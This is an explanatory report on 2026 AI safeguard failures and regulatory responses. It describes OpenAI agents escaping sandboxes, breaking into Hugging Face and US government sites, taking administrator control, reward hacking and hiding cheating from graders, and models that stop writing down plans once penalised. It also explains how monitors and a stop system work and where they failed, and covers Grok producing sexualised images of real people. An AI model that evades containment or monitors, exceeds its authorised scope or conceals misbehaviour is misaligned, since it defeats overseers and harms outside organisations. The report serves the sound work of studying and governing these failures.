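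To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones low severity. That rather broad category included a case in which the model tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' computing environments.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The same day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The new monitor watched employees' sessions with the long-horizon model and did not cover these other agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test in OpenAI's research environment.

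### A fix that lasted two days

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes weeks of warnings before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but the responders on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) faulted the company for not acting on these signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

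On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, removed the shared login that the agents had exploited and blocked the vulnerable functions. The patch worked against the old route, and the agents' first attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw and had a new message board the same day.

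The patch missed the second flaw and also left the agents' behaviour unchanged. The model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were available. OpenAI reviewed that training and found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for getting answers by improper means, and that it had increasingly probed its surroundings during one training run. The test also gave agents a reason to keep probing, because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

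Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on 19 July, more than 11 days after the agents had reached the internet. The same day, a different model regained administrator access with material the earlier agents had left behind.

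OpenAI then blocked the test and removed the shared service from the research environment. By 23 July its staff believed they had shut down every version of the models involved, but they found another one running on 29 July.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack. It had switched some of them off for the test, which was meant to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI's claim is reassuring for customers, but developers will still need to run models without those safeguards, and when they do, they depend on containment and monitoring.

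### The August requirements

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which was unreleased and had played no part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

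The new requirements also covered the research environment where the July attack had started. OpenAI isolated high-risk work more strictly and designed its network controls so that compromising a single system would not give an agent internet access. It also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. As in Anthropic's classifier system, detectors that need little computing power pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers. In OpenAI's system, these reviewers can alert staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

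According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that these safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the company's own post named the attack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. It had also built a test from the July failure, placing tempting targets near the hardest tasks from the original evaluation. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

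### The September escape

On 20 September a research model in training used a mistake in the network settings to reach the internet, where it contacted another company's chatbot. In its August revision, OpenAI had rebuilt its network controls to prevent unauthorised internet access, but one wrong setting was enough to defeat them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, described the earlier upgrades as insufficient.

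The monitoring part of the revision worked much better. It flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Stopping the model may have been harder, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed.

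OpenAI also replayed the July activity under the new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September result because OpenAI designed the monitoring knowing what had happened in July, while the September escape was new.

OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The public learned of the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI added that it expected to have to pause again.

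Three days later, OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

Also on 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company had held the model back to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had praised the original Astra at the start of September for staying within its scope, so if the report is right, good results on one version were a poor guide to how the next would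 behave.

### Training without the internet

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, and explained the new arrangements on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In August it had restricted the routes from its research systems to the internet but still allowed some work to fetch live pages. Under the new arrangements, it cut advanced training off from the live internet altogether. Models in training instead use an "offline world" of stored web pages, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains.

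Teams of OpenAI's own agents attacked these defences and found ways to escape their sandboxes, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no internet route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that take more effort, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

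Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier questioned whether such isolation would make a company acting alone safe enough to justify the burden. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), he argued that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. OpenAI's stored copy of the web lets training continue, but the isolation ends when customers start using a model, because their agents need the live web. Some misbehaviour may therefore first appear on the live web.

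In November OpenAI added a central stop system called Control Room. A model needs its permission to produce output, and if staff or the automated monitor withdraw that permission, the model stops within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research task that uses an agent also needs an approved safety case. If Control Room breaks down, advanced research models stop until it recovers, so an agent could not keep working by disabling it.

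### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. It halted external cyber evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and moved staff to security work. Like OpenAI, it first stopped the kind of activity that had gone wrong and then placed broader limits on its models.

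According to InfoCom, Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced offline training. OpenAI had already been training offline for three weeks when it made the announcement, so it started about a week before Anthropic. Both companies had concluded within a few months that they could not yet rely on their models to behave well with open internet access.

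### Removing the behaviour or hiding it

After an incident, a developer can repair the containment and also train the model not to repeat what it did. OpenAI plans to do more of this training, using reward systems that detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. But these systems can penalise only what they detect, so a model can score better either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways that are harder to detect.

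Suppose the cooking assistant writes working notes before it answers, and one note says, "I'm not allowed to give cake recipes, so I'll call this one bread." The developer penalises every answer that comes with such a note. The assistant may stop giving out cake recipes, or it may keep giving them out and stop writing the notes. The developer's measurements would improve equally in either case. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers found that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat often kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down.

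This would be especially damaging because the new monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning. The agents in the July attack sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but they wrote openly about it in their reasoning, so the attempts were easy to find afterwards. A model that had learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning could behave just as badly and set off fewer alerts.

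OpenAI says that during training and before deployment it measures "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This should reveal some of the damage, but researchers can measure missed behaviour only if they have another way of knowing it happened.

Astra's perfect score on the test built from the July attack is ambiguous in the same way. The model may have lost the tendency to attack nearby systems, or it may have learned to avoid targets that look like the ones in the test. It still solved some of the difficult tasks legitimately, which is mildly encouraging, but data on incidents in real use would be better evidence.

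### Where outside reviewers differed

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety research groups, to analyse the July attack. Their 91-page report covers only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so it leaves out the warnings in May and June. The reviewers and OpenAI agree that the agents coordinated through an improvised message board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions online, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not remove the agents' motive for the attack.

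In October the two groups reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The monitoring weakness matters because monitoring had been the most effective part of the August revision.

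Outsiders also uncovered activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. In September a team led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company then admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Nolan (2026) reported that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Another evaluator, Transluce, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it.

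OpenAI's containment does not cover tests that other organisations run. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services during a UK AI Security Institute test. The Institute considered these actions unsanctioned because they went beyond the test's boundary and the task did not require them.

In November OpenAI agreed to give METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire access to internal models and records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material on security or intellectual-property grounds.

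## What regulators do after a safeguard fails

OpenAI chose which outside reviewers could examine its systems and on what terms, but a regulator can demand answers from an unwilling company, fine it or block its service. Several governments used or threatened these powers in early 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make huge numbers of sexualised images.

### The Grok images and the restrictions that followed

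Users of X, Musk's social network, could ask Grok's account there to alter a photo of a real person. Grok complied with plain requests, so users didn't need a jailbreak. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Just over half of the images showed people in minimal clothing, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

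X first restricted the feature on Friday 9 January by limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). X has subscribers' payment details, so it can more easily identify anyone who breaks its rules. But TechSpot pointed out that non-subscribers could still create images in the separate Grok app, which does not post them publicly. The paywall therefore did more to clear the images from X than to stop people making them.

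On Wednesday 14 January X announced two more restrictions. It blocked the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also blocked users from generating new images of this kind, but only in places where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Because the second block depends on the user's location, it does not protect a woman in London if the person using her photo is somewhere these images are legal.

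Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that when the Associated Press checked the next morning, free users could still edit images with a button on X, on Grok's website and in its app. A free account in California could also generate images of people in bikinis.

Nine Reuters reporters ran a larger test, asking Grok for sexualized images based on clothed photos of themselves and one another. Reuters reported the test on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the full results. Grok's public account was no longer producing such images on the earlier scale, but the chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told it that the person was particularly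 vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests.

Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the reporters made so few requests that the difference could easily be due to chance, and xAI would not say whether it had changed anything. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so other developers had already built safeguards that xAI lacked. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit acts, so their results do not show whether Grok would have produced the most serious kinds of image.

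A reporter at The Verge found that Grok still undressed men in photos, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. He used photos of himself and did not need an account on the website. One reporter's test can't establish how the restrictions worked, but the result is what one would expect if xAI had restricted the kinds of images that drew the most complaints.

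### What the investigators could reach

Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok, and the Philippines said it was preparing to do the same. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access after receiving assurances from X. California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day X announced its second set of restrictions.

In Britain, the online safety regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026). In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. Ofcom welcomed X's restrictions on 15 January but kept the investigation open.

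The Online Safety Act limited what Ofcom could investigate because it covers images that users share or find through a search, but generally not images that a chatbot creates for one person. If such an image is pornographic, however, the provider must check users' ages. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. X's restrictions had worked best on its public feed, which Ofcom could investigate, and much less well in private use of the chatbot. The same day, the UK's privacy regulator began investigating how X and xAI had used people's personal data. Three days later, it became illegal in the UK to create such an image or ask for one, so the person requesting it could be liable even where Ofcom had no power over the service.

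Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X in October. It had found that users of some accounts could view pornography on X without proving they were adults, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok. X fixed this immediately. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator then stopped investigating whether X had met its child-safety duties, without making findings on them, to focus on illegal content. The illegal-content part of the case was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began.

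In January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January it opened a case under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Among other questions, the Commission is investigating whether X should have submitted a special risk report before it added Grok's functions to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

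Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. The Commission had not yet decided the case when she wrote on 3 December.

### The EU ban of December 2026

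While that case continued, the EU amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to comply. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The EU ban on AI apps that generate fake nude images also covers systems that weren't built for that purpose. A company breaks it by selling a system without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* describes the required standard as "adequate technical safeguards", which include ways to detect abuse. A weak safeguard can therefore make a general-purpose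 image generator illegal. The ban applies to both standalone apps and social networks.

"Adequate" is hard to define, since determined users can get past almost any safeguard. A system that complied with 82% of plain requests would surely be inadequate, but it is less clear what should happen to one that refuses every plain request but complies when a new jailbreak is used. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes an earlier proposal to exempt systems with effective measures "preventing users from creating such images". Read strictly, that wording might have exempted no image generator. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the final wording and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

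Enforcement of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes started slowly. On the first day, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites, according to research cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The same day, the Commission used its existing powers over platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping undressing apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

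Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not finished enforcing the Digital Services Act. She has a point about X, which the Act already covered. But the Act regulates platforms where content spreads, so it would do little about a small website that makes an image and sends it to one customer.

### When a developer must report an incident

The Grok images were public, so regulators learned about them from the press. Regulators depend on developers to report failures that only the developers can see. The EU, California and New York require such reports, but only for a limited set of events.

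The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, have their own reporting deadlines. The EU has postponed its main rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary Code of Practice specifies how many days they have.

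California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the term "critical safety incident". New York amended its law before it took effect and now largely follows California's definitions.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state |
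| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public safety authority | $1 million per violation |
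| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

None of these laws clearly requires a developer to report a jailbreak that has caused no known harm. The AI Act requires a report only if the incident has led to one of the harms it lists. The Grok images might qualify without any physical injury, because they may have breached laws protecting people's privacy and dignity. A universal jailbreak that a tester finds and reports privately would not qualify.

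The Code of Practice offers a less direct route. A developer that signs it must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and update it if something seriously undermines that explanation. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could seriously undermine the explanation even if nobody had misused the jailbreak, but the developer decides whether its explanation still holds.

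California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
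- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of the four can occur without harm, and it concerns what a model does to its developer. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would fall outside all four. The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. It injured nobody, so it would have to count as deception. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it does, because the agents hid their cheating from automated graders but described it openly in their reasoning.

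One practical reason to leave out harmless jailbreaks is their number. FAR.AI found hundreds of them in a single model, and officials who received every one would struggle to pick out the few that mattered. But "no known harm" may only mean that the developer has not found any, perhaps because it never searched its logs or has already deleted them.

The public will also learn little from the reports. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names.

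A report to one state's officials does not warn other developers either, although the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. The US government created a national clearinghouse by executive order on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. A clearinghouse collects reports from many organisations and passes them to others that need to act, so this one could in principle spread such warnings. But developers would have to tell it about bypasses that have not yet hurt anyone, which neither California nor New York requires them to report.

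### The Medicare notice

OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia shows how delays can build up before any legal deadline applies. In June 2026, one of its systems accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and gave notice on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

At least 72 days passed between the access and the notice. California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and New York's also depends on what the developer knows, so neither would have shortened the first part of the delay, from June to August. A developer that monitors its systems poorly can take months to notice a failure and still report it on time.

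The second part lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI discovered the access. A 72-hour deadline would have required notice by 3 September at the latest. OpenAI might have met California's 15-day deadline if it discovered the access on 26 August or later. But access to a portal does not by itself meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer reports it to California, not to the foreign agency whose system was involved. That agency needs the warning most, because it can check its own records and close the security gap.

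### Withdrawals, fines, reports and audits

Ordering a withdrawal is the quickest way to protect people after a safeguard fails. The US export controls on Fable 5 took the model away from every user within hours. But a withdrawal also stops harmless uses, and it doesn't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Ofcom has said that the law sets a high bar for blocking a site and that it is unlikely to block sites routinely, because of the effect on free expression.

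Fines take much longer. X's only fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million, followed a two-year investigation into issues including its blue checkmarks, which the Commission found deceptive. X is challenging the fine in court with US government support, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The Commission has made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases under the law but has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission replies to critics that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. It recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta, their owner, agreed to changes. The threat of a fine may therefore achieve more than these totals suggest, though a company that expects years of litigation has less reason to make changes quickly.

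Incident reports cost much less than a withdrawal or a long investigation, and they can reveal patterns across companies. But they do not fix anything, and they depend on the developer to notice an incident and classify it honestly.

An audit can find a weak safeguard before anyone is hurt, provided the auditor can examine it. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess their own risks and pay for an independent audit every year. X was subject to both requirements and still left Grok out of its risk reports. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot choose which built-in services to assess. The same problem could arise with AI developers, since OpenAI's deal with Apollo Research reportedly limits the review to models and periods agreed in advance.

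### Quick fixes and narrow ones

Regulators seem able to make companies act faster. In January, X introduced its paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline and its wider restrictions two days after the formal investigation began. But X also faced blocked access in two countries, a Californian investigation and worldwide criticism, and Ofcom had asked for an explanation, not a paywall. X's age checks are stronger evidence. Ofcom found that fault itself, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it, although there had been no comparable public outcry.

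But a company under pressure has the most reason to fix what the regulator can see. X's restrictions removed most of the images from its public feed, and officials generally welcomed the restrictions while Reuters reporters were still getting similar images from the chatbot in private. Judging by Anthropic's own evidence, its patch for Fable 5 also did more to satisfy officials than to make attacks harder.

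Numerical targets can have a similar effect, because a moderator can meet a deadline and still make the wrong decision. In May, X promised Ofcom that it would review suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of it within 48 hours, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that by October X was responding faster, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well it removed illegal material.

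Regulators can discourage narrow patches by testing a fix themselves before accepting it, with new wording and through every route a customer could use. Testing Grok this way would have taken little effort, since the Reuters reporters needed only 98 requests and photos of themselves to show that the chatbot was still producing the images.

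## What software, spam filtering and copy protection show about patching

Software companies have patched flaws for decades, and email providers have fought spam for nearly as long. Film studios designed a copy-protection system expecting pirates to break it. These fields have much longer records than AI safeguards do, so they offer better evidence on whether patching improves defenders' position over time or only keeps it from getting worse.

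### Whether software runs out of flaws

Patching makes a program safer in the long run only if the flaws start to run out. If a program has 100 serious flaws and its developers fix 50, attackers will have a harder time finding the rest. If it has 100,000, fixing 50 makes almost no difference.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he first presented at a workshop in 2004, looked for signs that the supply does run down. He assumed that researchers find flaws in random order, so the rate of discovery depends on how many flaws are left:

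rate = *N* × *b* × *e*^(−*bt*)

Here *N* is the number of flaws at release, *b* is how quickly researchers find them, and *t* is the time since release. Reports should fall along this curve if fixes are using up the supply of flaws, but stay level if that supply is practically endless.

Rescorla tested this on versions of four operating systems: Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. A US government database listed between 39 and 111 flaws for each. He found no clear downward trend in any of them. He then pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs and ignored several biases that exaggerate any decline. Even then, his most optimistic estimate was that finding half the flaws takes about two and a half years.

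He concluded that reporting a flaw might do more harm than good. A public announcement helps attackers because many users are slow to install the patch. In his model, announcing a flaw reduces the total cost of attacks only if

*p* × (*C*_private + *C*_public) > *C*_public

where *p* is the chance that a criminal would otherwise find the flaw, *C*_private is the cost of secret attacks before anyone notices, and *C*_public is the cost of attacks after the announcement. If secret attacks cost a quarter as much as public ones, *p* has to be above 80%. But if a program has an enormous number of flaws, a criminal is unlikely to find the same one, and *p* is close to zero. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, gave a rule of thumb of one serious security flaw per 3,000 lines of commercial code, which would mean thousands of flaws in a large product.

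Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, which used better data on a single system. The database Rescorla used often left out older versions of a program, which made flaws look newer than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead searched the change history of OpenBSD, a free operating system, to find when each flaw entered the code. They found 140 flaws over seven and a half years and 15 versions. Of these, 87 were already present when the study began.

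They concentrated on these 87 flaws because later code could not add to their number. People reported 58 in the first half of the study period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. According to the model that best fitted the data, the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42, and people had found roughly two-thirds of the original flaws by the end. But progress was slow, with the median flaw surviving at least 2.6 years.

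The result may not apply to most software. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers had long prioritized security. They also couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so waning interest could explain some of the decline. Effort does seem to matter. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

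Later evidence mostly supports Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser, with 1,630 flaws. Both programs became more secure over time. The improvement seems to come from repairing old code and then leaving most of it alone, not necessarily from today's developers writing safer code than their predecessors. In OpenBSD, at least 61% of the code in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first.

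### Patches that miss the cause

A patch can also fail to fix its target flaw or introduce a new error. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. They looked for flaws that developers had returned to more than a day after the first fix, then checked 50 of these by hand. In 26 cases the original fix was incomplete, and in 17 it had caused a new error. From this sample they estimated that about 7% of all security fixes are incomplete and about 5% break something else.

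An incomplete fix typically stayed incomplete for half a year. The true failure rate is probably higher than the one Li and Paxson measured, since they could count only the failures that developers later noticed and linked to the original flaw.

Attackers often exploit such failures. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, tracked "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Maddie Stone, who wrote its annual reviews, counted how many closely resembled known flaws. She published the first count in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), a partial count for 2022 in the middle of that year, and the full 2022 count in *The ups and downs of 0-days* (2023), after the work had moved to another Google team.

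| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants of known flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Stone said some attackers in 2020 had to change only "a line or two of code" to get a working attack again (quoted in WeLiveSecurity, 2021). These shares cover only detected attacks. Defenders may detect variants more easily because they know what to look for, in which case variants make up a smaller share of all zero-days than of detected ones.

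Stone gives examples of how the patches failed. In one part of Windows, developers blocked the route the demonstration attack had taken but left the underlying flaw, so attackers reached it by another route. Apple tried to fix an iPhone flaw by checking that a number was not too large, but did not check whether it was too small. Developers of WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 but accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were using the flaw in 2022.

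Stone recommends finding the root cause before writing a patch, searching for similar flaws elsewhere in the code, and showing the planned fix to the person who reported the problem. She acknowledges that these steps can conflict with protecting users quickly. She wants to force attackers to start from scratch each time someone catches them, because finding a new flaw and working out how to exploit it takes time and money.

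Stone also reported that in 2022 different attackers were increasingly using the same flaws. This is evidence against Rescorla's most pessimistic possibility, that the supply of usable flaws is practically endless, because attackers working separately would then rarely find the same ones.

Defenders have made more progress where they redesigned products to make whole classes of attack harder. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, a historic low. The Google researchers think this shows that stronger browser defences are working, although attackers have also become better at hiding. But nearly half of the zero-days in 2025 were in business software and equipment, the highest share yet.

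### What a patch tells attackers

Attackers can also use a software patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the program before and after the update. What changed usually points to the flaw. Anyone who has not installed the patch is then easier to attack than before. In 2004 Rescorla could cite only persistent rumours that criminals used patches this way. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) automatically generated attacks on five Microsoft programs from the company's patches.

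Open-source projects can give attackers an even earlier warning. Their developers often add a fix to the public code before they announce the flaw or send users an update. Li and Paxson found that this gap was longer than a week for more than half of the flaws they studied. An attacker who watches the code can learn about the flaw before most of the people who need the patch.

The time between a patch and the first attacks therefore matters as much as the time it takes to write the patch. A company that installs updates every Sunday is safe if attackers need a month to turn a patch into an attack, but exposed for most of the week if they need only a day. Stone found that patches have taken so long to reach some Android phones that attackers could use publicly known flaws as if they were zero-days.

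AI should leave defenders less time, because language models can read a code change and write an attack based on it. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic reported that even its small Haiku model could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. In March 2026, Charrier and colleagues predicted that attackers would use AI that year to find flaws and develop exploits faster. They had already seen the gap between disclosure and widespread attacks shrink, but linked this to Chinese espionage groups that had become better at developing and sharing exploits. The evidence that defenders have less time is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI is the main reason.

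### Predicting a spammer's cheapest disguise

Spam filters resemble AI safeguards more closely than software patches do, because both learn what to block and what to allow. Early filters learned which words were common in spam, and spammers responded by misspelling those words or adding innocent ones. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues asked whether a filter could predict such changes instead of reacting to them.

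They treated the contest as a game. The filter is a simple one, called naive Bayes, which scores an email by adding up the evidence from each feature *xᵢ*, such as the presence of a particular word:

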